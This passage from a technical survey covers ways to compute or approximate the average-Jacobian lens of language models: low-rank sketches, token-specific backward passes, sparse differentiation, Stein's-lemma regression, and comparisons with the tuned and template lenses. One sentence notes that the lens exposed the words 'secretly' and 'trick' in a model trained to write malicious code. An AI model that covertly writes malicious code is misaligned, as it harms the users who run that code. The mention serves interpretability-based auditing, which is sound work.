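Saini and colleagues refitted the lens with new crops and new probes, which varied both sources of noise, and the resulting subspaces had an overlap of 0.962, where 1 means identical. Averaging over images contributes to this agreement, since two fits to the same single image by different methods overlapped by only 0.69. The 64 directions hold 76.5% of the trace, so the part of J that the projection discards still has 48% of J's norm. The projection is therefore a poor copy of J, but it matches human scores better than weighting all directions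 equally. On a standard set of distorted images, the rank correlation with those scores was 0.784 when all 384 directions counted equally and 0.850 with the 64 leading ones.

*Q-WAM* uses the same estimator to decide which activation directions in a robot-control model to keep in 16-bit precision while it stores the rest in four bits. The eigenvalues of the estimated matrix fall by orders of magnitude within a few dozen directions, so the 16-bit part is small. The damage predicted from the matrix for each layer had a correlation of 0.95 with the damage measured when only that layer ran in four bits. The size of each layer's rounding error, which standard methods try to minimize, had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured damage. In simulation, the compressed models' success rates were within 1.1 percentage points of those of the 16-bit originals.

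Whether Q-WAM's 12 probes per frame are a good division of the work follows from a standard calculation. Let $V_f$ be the variance between frames and $V_p$ the variance that a single probe adds, and let $c_f$ and $c_b$ be the costs of one forward run and one backward pass. For a fixed total cost, the error is smallest with

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{V_p\, c_f}{V_f\, c_b}}$$

probes per frame. If the two costs are equal, 12 is the best number only when the probe variance is 144 times the frame variance. When frames differ more than that, fewer probes on more frames would give a better estimate, provided that more frames are available.

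*RB-LDC* uses a sensitivity matrix of this kind to decide how strongly to protect each direction of an image generator's internal code against noise. It proves that if the estimated matrix is between a and b times the true matrix in every direction, the resulting design has at most b/a times the lowest achievable risk. An estimate within 20% of the true matrix in every direction therefore gives at most 1.5 times the lowest achievable risk.

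*J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest case to a language-model lens, and the least documented. It has a language model reason in several cycles and pass a list of J-lens coefficients from one cycle to the next instead of written text. The lens for Qwen3-8B-Base comes from "randomized low-rank estimates" of the average Jacobian over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The main text refers to an appendix for the estimator and doesn't give the rank, the number of probes or any measure of the lens's accuracy.

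The benchmark results offer only indirect evidence about the quality of the approximation. The version without extra training averaged 47.9 over eight benchmarks, against 47.5 for the best competing method, a gap smaller than the reported standard deviations. When Wu and colleagues replaced the lens coordinates with a learned state in an ablation, the average over four benchmarks fell from 53.9 to 50.9. So the lens is useful, but without a comparison against an exact lens, it is unclear how much was lost by approximating. The rank matters in this application because in a rank-r lens the vectors for all vocabulary tokens lie in one r-dimensional subspace. Any part of an activation outside that subspace can't pass to the next cycle.

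### Low rank plus a diagonal

The residual connection adds an identity matrix to the Jacobian. The identity is the worst case for low-rank approximation because all its singular values are equal. For the matrix with 36 strong directions, the best rank-64 approximation has an error of 46%, nearly all of it from the flat part of its spectrum. If that matrix is the identity plus a rank-36 matrix, subtracting the identity first leaves only the rank-36 matrix, which 36 probes recover exactly.

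As with the outer-product estimator, the subtraction requires no extra passes. The copy is then the identity plus a low-rank correction, and applying it to an activation takes only one extra vector addition.

The residual path doesn't always contribute a multiple of the identity, because some methods, such as the lens in *J-CoT*, differentiate the final residual stream after normalization. The common RMS normalization divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Its derivative is a diagonal matrix minus a rank-one matrix, so on each prompt the residual path contributes a low-rank plus diagonal matrix.

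*Sketching Low-Rank Plus Diagonal Matrices* (2025) presents SKETCHLORD, an algorithm that jointly estimates the low-rank and diagonal parts of a matrix from random-sign sketches when neither part is known. Estimating one part and subtracting it before estimating the other carries errors from the first step into the second. A diagonal estimate made first also includes the diagonal of the low-rank part, and a low-rank estimate made first absorbs some of the diagonal part.

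*Sketching Low-Rank Plus Diagonal Matrices* tests SKETCHLORD on 5,000-row synthetic matrices of the form L + ξD, where L is approximately low-rank, D is diagonal, and ξ is 0, 0.1, 1 or 10. It compares SKETCHLORD with a low-rank method, a diagonal method, and the two applied in sequence, in either order. The paper reports that SKETCHLORD recovers the matrices accurately when both parts are present. At ξ = 0, where there is no diagonal term, the plain sketched SVD usually did best.

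For the normalized lens, the simpler remedy of computing the main diagonal term and subtracting it like the identity may be enough. This term comes from the learned weights and the average reciprocal of the root-mean-square size, which ordinary forward runs provide. SKETCHLORD would be more useful for diagonal structure that arises in the trained layers, for instance if they amplify some coordinates of the residual stream more than others. The spectra measured on GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2-2B are for J with the residual path included, so they don't show how well a low-rank approximation of J − I would work.

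## Computing only the directions that are needed

Low-rank methods search for the directions that J stretches most, but a researcher who already knows which words or directions matter can compute only those. Each one takes one pass per prompt, and the only sampling error comes from the choice of prompts.

### One backward pass per token

A token's J-lens vector is its row of $W_U J$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If $w$ is the token's row of $W_U$, the lens vector is $J^\top w$, which takes one VJP per prompt to compute. The procedure is the same as in the full sweep, except that the backward pass starts from $w$ instead of a one-hot vector.

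Averaging and multiplying by w can happen in either order, so the result is exactly the vector that the full lens would give for the same prompts. For example, if the Jacobian J has rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), a token with w = (1, 1) has the lens vector (2, 11). Its score on the activation (3, 4) is 2 × 3 + 11 × 4 = 50. Multiplying J by (3, 4) first gives (50, 0), whose dot product with (1, 1) is also 50. If the model's final normalization has a learned weight for each coordinate, the software should multiply w by those weights before the pass.

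Computing the vectors for C tokens takes C backward passes per prompt, and each pass covers all earlier layers. This takes fewer passes than the full sweep only when C is less than the hidden size d, because d passes give the whole matrix, and multiplying by it gives the vector for any token. The model card *Kimi K3* lists a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, so in the running example 7,168 passes per prompt are enough to compute all 160,000 vectors. The table uses the 2.6 seconds per pass that Fireworks AI measured.

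| Lens vectors | Passes per prompt | Time per prompt | Ten prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100 | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 43 minutes | 7.2 hours | 30 days |
| Whole vocabulary | 7,168 | 5.25 hours | 2.2 days | 219 days |

A shorter list of tokens can also improve accuracy by leaving time for more prompts. A full sweep of ten prompts takes one machine 2.2 days. In that time, it can process 717 prompts for 100 tokens, or 72 prompts for 1,000 tokens. If prompts differ as much as they seemed to in the DeepSeek Coder fit, and the chosen vectors vary as much as the matrix does overall, the typical error falls from 63% to 7.5% for 100 tokens and 24% for 1,000.

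Swapping one concept for another takes only two vectors. *JLence* computed the vectors for "France" and "China" and swapped the activation's components along them in the middle layers of several open models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the model's answer about the continent changed from Europe to Asia, with a probability of 0.90, and its answer to a control question about Germany barely changed. On the larger Gemma-2-9b, the swap also changed the control answer from Berlin to Beijing, so exact vectors don't guarantee a selective edit.

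### What a list of tokens leaves out

The main drawback of computing only listed directions is missing any concept that nobody thought to list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, words an auditor might well have listed. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway", which few people would have listed. The list can also be in the wrong language. In *JLence*, Qwen2.5 7B answered "Darkness" when asked what it was afraid of, while the lens showed the Chinese word for "unknown", which a list of English words would have missed.

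A partial list also gives no probabilities and no ranks within the vocabulary, because both depend on the scores of all the other tokens. It does rank the listed tokens against one another, since the final rescaling multiplies all their scores by the same factor. Adding random tokens to the list allows a rough estimate of a listed token's rank in the vocabulary. If the token scores higher than all of 100 random tokens, it is in the top 3% with 95% confidence. In a vocabulary of 160,000, the top 3% is 4,800 tokens, so this estimate is too coarse to show whether the token would appear in a lens readout, which usually shows only the first few.

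### One forward pass per direction

In other cases, researchers know the direction but not which words it affects. For example, they may add a steering vector v to a model's activations to change its behavior. One Jacobian-vector product (JVP) per prompt gives v's effect on the final residual stream. Averaging these products over prompts and multiplying the average once by the unembedding matrix gives v's average effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary.

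In the running example, this takes 43 minutes for 1,000 prompts if a JVP takes as long as a backward pass, and about 1.8 hours if a JVP takes 2.5 times as long. The researcher doesn't need a list of words, but the result covers only one direction at one layer.

*JLence* reads single activations this way, using finite differences in place of exact JVPs. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st in the vocabulary at layers 8 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B. The logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers. Larger models needed a larger finite-difference step. On Gemma-2-9b, rounding raised the error from 0.5% at a step of 0.1 to 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001.

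This approach takes a lot of compute when there are many activations to read. A 128-token text has 11,776 activations across the 92 earlier layers of the running example, and each needs its own JVP on every prompt of the lens corpus. These JVPs cross half the network on average, so together they equal 5,888 full-depth passes per prompt, close to the 7,168 needed for the full sweep. The full sweep also produces a matrix that works for any later text.

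Forward and reverse mode complement each other. A researcher can use JVPs to score a few suspicious activations against every word in the vocabulary, add the high-scoring words to the list, and compute those words' lens vectors with backward passes. Each lens vector can then score any number of activations, with one dot product per activation.

### Jacobian Scopes

Token attribution asks which words of a prompt influenced a prediction most. It concerns a single text, so there is no average over prompts, and one backward pass is enough for all the input tokens. Liu and colleagues write y for the final, normalized hidden state at the last position, and $J_t$ for its Jacobian with respect to the embedding of input token t. They choose a direction v in the output space and define the influence of token t as

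$$\text{Influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|.$$

A backward pass from v gives the vector $v^\top J_t$ at every input position t, and the length of this vector is the influence of token t on v·y. If the embedding of token t moves by a small vector δ, then v·y changes by about $v^\top J_t \delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a small move of length ε therefore changes v·y by at most about ε times the influence, and a move along $v^\top J_t$ reaches that limit.

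The method has three variants, which differ only in v.

- **Semantic Scope** uses the unembedding vector of one chosen token, so it explains that token's score.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole predicted distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of $W_U^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W_U$, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities.
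- **Temperature Scope** uses y divided by its own length. The scores are proportional to the length of y, so a longer y makes the distribution more sharply peaked, and this variant explains the model's confidence.

The eigenvector for Fisher Scope can be computed without further passes through the network, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix and its transpose. Each multiplication takes little compute compared with a pass through a large model.

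Liu and colleagues used Semantic Scope on LLaMA-3.2 1B to trace a prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Temperature Scope suits number sequences, where many neighboring values are plausible, so choosing one to explain would be arbitrary. When the model continued a chaotic time series, the most influential inputs were earlier stretches that resembled the latest one.

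To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and IWSLT2017, where it translates from German to English. The comparison methods were Input × Gradient, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient and takes the length of the result, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives the combined fall for the larger model of each family, with LAMBADA first and translation second. A larger fall is better, and the standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02.

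| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.43 / 1.20 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.12 / 0.77 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.70 / 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 / 0.78 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.78 / 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 / 0.76 | 1.55 / 1.20 | 1.78 / 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 / 0.80 | 1.41 / 1.15 | 1.81 / 1.20 |

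Fisher Scope matched or beat both older methods in all twelve comparisons, counting three smaller models, but its lead over Input × Gradient was only 0.02 to 0.11. The other two variants were less consistent. Semantic Scope trailed Input × Gradient on both Qwen models, and Temperature Scope trailed it on translation with both Gemma models. Fisher Scope's performance is more interesting because it doesn't use the correct token, whose probability the test measures.

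Jacobian Scopes and Input × Gradient each take one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients takes about 100 times as much computation. On a small GPU, the backward pass for one short translation example took 0.027 seconds. In the running example, explaining one prediction would take about 2.6 seconds, while computing the full Jacobians would take 5.25 hours.

The scores are still local measures of small changes, whereas the test deletes whole tokens. They also tend to be high for the first tokens of a text, which lens fits usually skip.

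### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A list can also consist of features that the model is using at the moment. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder computes the feature strengths s, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$s = \phi(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}} s + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

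There are many more features than coordinates in x. In Farnik and colleagues' version, φ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat x$ and x. Many of the resulting features correspond to concepts people can recognize.

Farnik and colleagues train two autoencoders, one on the input and one on the output of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. They then study the Jacobian from input features to output features. With 32,000 features on each side, this matrix has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k features are active on each side, so with k = 32, all entries outside a 32 × 32 block are zero by construction. That leaves 1,024 entries per token to compute.

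Automatic differentiation would need 32 backward passes for this block. Farnik and colleagues avoid them with a formula. A GPT-2-style MLP multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$, applies a function to each coordinate of the result z (after adding an offset), and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$. By the chain rule, the block is

$$J_{\text{active}} = \big(E\,W_2\big)\,\operatorname{diag}\big(\phi'_{\text{MLP}}(z)\big)\,\big(W_1 D\big),$$

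where E holds the encoder rows of the k active output features and D the decoder columns of the k active input features. The calculation takes three matrix multiplications and a few operations on single coordinates.

The block is fast enough to compute that the training loss can include it. Farnik and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that each output feature comes to depend on few input features. On Pythia-70m, training a pair of autoencoders with the penalty took 72 minutes on one consumer GPU. Training a single ordinary autoencoder took 33 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9% to the time needed to train two.

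With a moderate penalty, the Jacobians had far fewer large entries, the autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well, and the features' automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in the same models with random weights, so the sparsity partly reflects what the models learned.

Even where a derivative is near zero, a large change in the input could have a large effect on the output. Farnik and colleagues therefore subtracted 1 from input features, whose median strength was 2.5, in Pythia-410m. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the Jacobian entry predicted the size of the output change almost exactly. This is much better evidence for the linear reading than we have for Jacobians across a whole network, but it concerns one MLP at a time. The formula also needs changes for the gated MLPs of most recent models.

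The closed form does not apply across many layers, but the computation can still be restricted to active features. In the running example, computing the effects on 32 chosen output features at one position would take 32 backward passes, or 83 seconds. This restriction would save less computation when averaging over prompts, because different texts activate different features and their small blocks together soon cover much of the large matrix.

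### Coloring the columns when the zeros are known

A Jacobian with many zeros can take far fewer than d products even if one wants all of it. Consider

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the positions of the zeros are known but not the other values. Columns 1 and 3 have no nonzero entry in the same row, and neither do columns 2 and 4. The probe (1, 0, 1, 0) returns (2, 1, 4, 0), the sum of columns 1 and 3, and the pattern shows which column each number belongs to. The probe (0, 1, 0, 1) returns (1, 3, 1, 5) and completes the matrix, so two JVPs do the work of four.

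Curtis, Powell and Reid proposed this trick in 1974, according to *An Illustrated Guide to Automatic Sparse Differentiation* (ICLR Blogposts). Grouping the columns is a graph-coloring problem. Each column is a point, a line joins any two columns that overlap, and joined points must get different colors. Columns of the same color share a pass, so the number of colors is the number of passes. Finding the smallest number is intractable in general, so software colors the columns one at a time, giving each the first color that none of its neighbors has.

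*asdex* (Hill and Dalle, 2026) describes a JAX package that follows sets of input indices through a program's operations to find which inputs can affect which outputs. It then colors the columns or rows, runs one pass per color and puts the resulting values in their places in the Jacobian. A matrix whose nonzeros lie in b adjacent diagonals needs b colors, whatever its size. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude on problems from scientific computing, graph networks and optimization.

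The pattern may include entries that turn out to be zero, but it must include every nonzero one. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) points out that a missed entry corrupts the value computed for another. If the matrix above also had 0.5 in row 2, column 1, the second entry of the first product would be 1.5, and the software would assign all of it to column 3.

Random probes can require fewer products than coloring. If no row has more than s nonzeros, s JVPs with Gaussian probes give s equations for the at most s unknowns in each row. *Fixed-sparsity matrix approximation from matrix-vector products* (2024) shows that this recovers the matrix exactly. Musco and Ramesh (2026), in *Nearly Instance Optimal Sparse Matrix Approximation from Matrix-Vector Products*, allow both JVPs and VJPs. They repeatedly delete every row and column with at most k nonzeros, and the smallest k that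 empties the matrix is the pattern's degeneracy. For any pattern, every method needs at least that many products, and twice as many random ones are enough.

An arrowhead matrix, whose nonzeros fill the first row, the first column and the diagonal, has degeneracy 2, so four products are enough to recover it at any size. Coloring the columns would take one product per column, since they all overlap in the first row. A d × d matrix with no known zeros has degeneracy d, and no method is guaranteed to recover it from fewer than d products, even if it chooses each probe based on earlier results.

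### Compressed sensing when the zeros are unknown

A few matrix-vector products can be enough to recover a sparse matrix, even if the positions of its nonzero entries are unknown. Suppose each row has a single nonzero entry. Multiplying the row (0, 0, 5, 0) by the probes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4) gives 5 and 15. The first result is the entry's value, and the second divided by the first is its position, 3. Each product applies the probe to every row, so the same two products recover the whole matrix.

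Compressed sensing extends this idea to rows with s nonzeros. It uses random probes and picks, from all the rows that fit the products, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. According to *Gradient Estimation with Simultaneous Perturbation and Compressive Sensing* (2015), this recovers a sparse vector of length n with high probability from a number of measurements proportional to s log n. At hidden size 7,168, ln n is about 8.9, so even if the constant of proportionality were 1, the method would save nothing once rows had more than about 800 nonzeros.

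Choromanski and Sindhwani combined the two ideas in 2017 for functions that software can run but not differentiate, such as physics simulators. Their algorithm, rainbow, starts from a rough pattern of which inputs affect which outputs, which may include dependencies that don't exist. It colors the inputs, gives all inputs of one color the same random perturbation, and solves a convex optimization problem for the compressed matrix. The optimization can also use symmetry or bounds on the entries, and it tolerates noise. The method suits robotics because most joints directly affect only a few others. *A derivative-free Levenberg-Marquardt method for sparse nonlinear least squares problems* (2025) similarly uses compressed sensing to build Jacobian models for optimization.

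### Why residual-stream Jacobians gain little

These methods barely help with the Jacobian between two residual streams, because it has almost no exact zeros. A single normalization step makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate, because the root-mean-square is computed from all of them. Attention and MLPs then mix the coordinates further with dense weight matrices. A pattern detector would mark all 51.4 million entries of the running example as possible nonzeros, and the coloring would need 7,168 colors.

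The only large block of guaranteed zeros arises because later positions can't affect earlier ones. For the Jacobian between all pairs of positions in a text with an even number of tokens, the degeneracy is half the matrix's width, so no method could save more than a factor of two. The lens sums over target positions, so it doesn't benefit from these zeros.

Treating small entries as zeros is risky, because thousands of them can add up to a large error in each recovered entry. Compressed sensing is less sensitive to small entries, and it also works if the rows are sparse in another basis, as long as that basis is known. Farnik and colleagues had to train autoencoders on 300 million tokens to find a sparser basis for one MLP, and even in that basis the entries between active features were mostly close to zero rather than exactly zero.

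J always becomes diagonal when its inputs and outputs are written in terms of its singular directions, and a single product with a vector of ones would then give all 7,168 singular values. However, finding those directions takes as many products as computing J itself.

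## Estimating the average Jacobian without derivatives

Every method so far multiplies the Jacobian by chosen vectors. A lens requires only the average Jacobian over many texts, and Stein's lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that this average equals the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression when the inputs are Gaussian. If activations were Gaussian, a researcher could run the model over text, record the activations at two layers, and compute the lens from their covariances. This would require no backward passes and far less compute than an exact sweep. But activations aren't Gaussian, and the regression also includes influences that a derivative leaves out.

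### Stein's lemma

Let x be a Gaussian number with mean μ, variance σ² and density p. The slope of the density is

$$p'(x) = -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(x).$$

For a differentiable function g, integration by parts moves the derivative from g to p:

$$\mathbb{E}[g'(x)] = \int g'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int g(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g(x),x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}.$$

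The boundary term vanishes as long as the tails of p decay faster than g grows. The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line fitted to the points (x, g(x)). For g(x) = x³ and a standard normal x, the average derivative is E[3x²] = 3, and the slope is E[x⁴] = 3.

The same argument works for vectors. If h is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and f maps it to another vector, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \operatorname{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = W^*,$$

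where W* is the matrix in the best linear prediction Wh + b of f(h). Yan and colleagues use this identity to interpret the J-lens. In their account h is the activation at one position, f(h) is the average final residual-stream vector from that position onwards, and the lens approximates the best linear forecast of that average.

The lemma suggests a simple algorithm:

1. Run the model over ordinary text.
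2. At every source position t, take the activation x at layer ℓ and the sum y of the final residual-stream vectors from t to the end of the text.
3. Subtract the mean of x and the mean of y at that position. The position matters because early positions have more terms in their sum.
4. Add up the products xxᵀ and yxᵀ over all samples, and divide by their number to get the covariances $C_{xx}$ and $C_{yx}$.
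5. Compute $\hat W = C_{yx}(C_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where λ is zero or a small positive number.

### How much text the regression needs

Each row of W has 7,168 unknown slopes and an offset in the running example, so fewer than 7,169 samples leave infinitely many matrices that fit perfectly. An accurate fit takes many more. Let R² be the fraction of the variance of y that the best linear map explains. For n independent Gaussian samples with noise that doesn't depend on x, the squared relative error of the fitted map's predictions, compared with those of the best map, is on average

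$$\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n-d-2}.$$

If the best map explains half of the variance, reaching an error of 10% takes about 724,000 samples, or 101 per coordinate. If it explains only a tenth, which may be more realistic when y includes tokens far in the future, it takes 6.5 million.

This formula weights each direction by how much activations vary along it. The Frobenius norm weights all directions equally, including those in which activations hardly vary and the regression estimates W poorly. Suppose half of the directions have 1% of the variance of the other half, and W stretches both halves equally. The squared error in the Frobenius norm is then 25 times larger than the formula gives, and an error of 10% takes 18 million samples even when R² is one half. Neighboring positions in a text also share nearly all of their later tokens, so their samples are far from independent and even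 more are needed.

Using a positive λ, known as ridge regularization, reduces the noise in poorly measured directions. It multiplies the slope along a direction of variance v by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.01, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its slope, while one of variance 0.01 keeps half. This shrinkage adds bias, which may affect directions that matter to a lens. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a large effect in the average Jacobian can explain arbitrarily little of the activations' variance. Regressing y − x instead of y is a sensible precaution, because the penalty then pulls the map towards the identity, which the residual path contributes anyway, rather than towards zero.

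Forward passes on even 18 million tokens take only about as much arithmetic as exact Jacobians for 20 prompts of 128 tokens. They also run much faster for the same amount of arithmetic, because engineers have worked hard on their speed. LMSYS (2026) reports serving Kimi K3 at 2,633 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, 18 million tokens take about two GPU-hours, whereas Fireworks AI needed 42 GPU-hours for one short passage. Serving speed is only a rough guide, since serving software doesn't normally save activations. Saving them all would take 24 terabytes for 92 layers, but the running sums in step 4 need only 38 gigabytes and add about 9% to the arithmetic.

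### Why the slope is not the average derivative

With enough text, sampling error goes away, but more text doesn't reduce the difference between the least-squares slope and the average derivative.

Part of this bias comes from the shape of the distribution. Yan and colleagues start from a version of the lemma that holds for any smooth density p, provided the boundary terms vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)^\top], \qquad s(h) = \nabla \log p(h).$$

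The vector s(h) is called the score. For a Gaussian it equals −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). For any other distribution there is a leftover term r(h), and the bias is

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

The bias is zero if f is linear or the input is Gaussian. For example, let x have the density $e^{-|x|}/2$, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The average derivative of x³ is then 6, but the least-squares slope is 12, because rare large values of x dominate the regression. The slope can also be too small. For a function that equals x between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side, the average derivative is 0.63 and the slope is 0.45.

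Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, and a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These outliers strongly affect a covariance, whereas the average Jacobian weights every position equally. Yan and colleagues accept that the Gaussian case is special, and they estimated the bias at each layer of Qwen3-8B. The bias shrinks as the source layer approaches the target layer, and so does the error that even the best linear prediction makes because of curvature. They think this partly explains why the J-lens fails in early layers. However, their combined measure of the two errors is hard to interpret because it adds a squared error in outputs to a squared error in slopes.

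The two papers differ on how much the bias matters. The lemma can help explain why J-lens readouts look like forecasts even if it holds only roughly. Using it to compute the matrix requires the bias to be smaller than the acceptable error, and the outliers make that doubtful, especially in early layers. Correcting the bias would require learning the score of a distribution in 7,168 dimensions, which is itself a hard problem.

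The second source of bias is correlation between positions, which would remain even if every activation were Gaussian and the network were linear. A later output depends on activations at many positions, but the regression includes only one of them. Suppose that y = x + 2z, where x is the activation at the source position and z comes from an earlier token. The derivative with respect to x is 1. If x and z are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the slope of y on x is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, because a high x usually comes with a high z. Stein's lemma still holds, but it gives the slope of E[y | x] = 2x rather than the derivative of y with z held fixed.

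Including every position in the regression would fix this in the linear case. For texts of 128 tokens, the regression would have 917,504 input coordinates, so it would require at least that many texts and a covariance matrix of 3.4 terabytes.

After fitting Ŵ, a researcher can measure the total bias by using random backward probes to estimate the norm of the average Jacobian minus Ŵ. In the running example, 100 shared probes on 100 prompts take 7.2 hours on one machine. The estimate needs the same correction for scatter between prompts as the norm of an average Jacobian.

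### Correlated concepts and the tuned lens

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda uses an activation that represents basketball to explain how these biases would affect a readout. A regression predicts the final layer in contexts where the model represents basketball, so its prediction includes whatever later layers usually compute in those contexts. A derivative measures the effect of slightly strengthening that representation on an arbitrary prompt. The change is too small to trigger those later computations, so the readout stays closer to what the activation contains now.

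A regression on the whole activation can separate two concepts that often occur together if the activation represents them along different directions, but it can't separate a concept from information at other positions or from conclusions that later layers reach through nonlinear steps. Nanda's argument is therefore most relevant to multi-step reasoning, where the answer follows predictably from an intermediate concept.

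The best available test is Anthropic's comparison with the tuned lens, in the appendix of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The tuned lens has one affine map per layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ plus an offset $b_\ell$, and reads an activation as

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Nanda describes this as a regression between residual streams. Strictly speaking, training fits the map to the model's next-token probabilities rather than to residual-stream vectors, but the map also learns from correlations across texts.

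On the six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens came last, behind even the untrained logit lens. It recovered almost none of the concepts on two of the sets, where the next token was a period or a line break. It typically failed by skipping ahead to the answer. For a question about the color of the fourth planet from the sun, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

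The J-lens directions also influenced the model's answers more. On multi-step questions, removing the intermediate concept's direction changed the output distribution about twice as much with J-lens vectors as with vectors from either other lens. Swapping two concepts with J-lens vectors changed the answer to the matching one substantially more often, in all three model sizes.

The order reverses on next-token agreement. The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. A fitted map is therefore better for researchers who want an early forecast of the output.

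These results support Nanda's explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of using regression instead of differentiation. The tuned lens is trained to predict only the next token, while the J-lens also includes effects on later tokens. Nanda notes that J-lens variants limited to a single token beat the logit lens only mildly on these tests, so much of the J-lens's lead may come from the later tokens. But the logit lens doesn't account for later tokens either, and it recovered more intermediates than the tuned lens, so fitting the map to the model's predictions seems to hurt recovery somewhat by itself.

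The early layers provide less evidence. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage in predicting the next token comes from its offset, which is the same for every activation. A cleaner test would be to regress summed final residual-stream vectors on activations and compare the result with a J-lens computed from the same texts.

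### The template lens

The same appendix describes a method that takes Stein's lemma as its motivation. The template lens builds a vector for any word on a list, including words such as "photosynthesis" that take several tokens and so have no J-lens vector. It does this in four steps:

1. Claude writes short passages that end just before the word w would naturally appear, on varied topics and without using w.
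2. The model reads the passages, and the average of its activations at the final position gives a vector $\mu_w$ for each layer.
3. Subtracting the overall mean μ removes what the passages for all words have in common.
4. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot from passage to passage.

The result is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

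Let g(x) be the probability that the model continues with w. For a single token, a J-lens vector approximates the average gradient of g. By the lemma, this gradient equals Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)] if activations are Gaussian. If g is close to 1 on the passages for w and close to 0 on all others, the expectation is $\mu_w - \mu$ times the share of passages written for w. The average gradient is then the template up to scale, apart from the ridge term. Gurnee and colleagues point out that activations aren't Gaussian and that g depends on more than x.

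Anthropic's list had about 12,700 common words. On 126 multi-step questions whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well on single-token concepts but got sharply worse as concepts got longer, while the template lens stayed roughly constant. Swapping concepts in 112 pairs of questions showed the same pattern. In one example, swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first tokens did not.

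The single-token results are more relevant to Stein's lemma, because there both lenses are meant to estimate the same quantity. On the new questions, the template lens was slightly worse than the J-lens at readouts and modestly better at swaps, but the pattern was reversed on an older set of 50 concepts. So an estimate from forward passes can come close to the J-lens in practice, though good task scores don't show that the vectors agree. The template lens also has some of the tuned lens's problems. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, and a few irrelevant words appear in so many readouts that the researchers had to filter them out. At the last layer, counting only words on the list, the model's next word was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time.

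*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports weaker results on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It used 2,400 questions with multi-token concepts and a list of 38,400 entries that covered only 25.7% of the concepts.

| Test of the template lens | Range over five models |
|---|---|
| Concept in the top ten, original list | 19.9% to 23.5% |
| Concept in the top ten, after adding it to the list | 67.5% to 80.8% |
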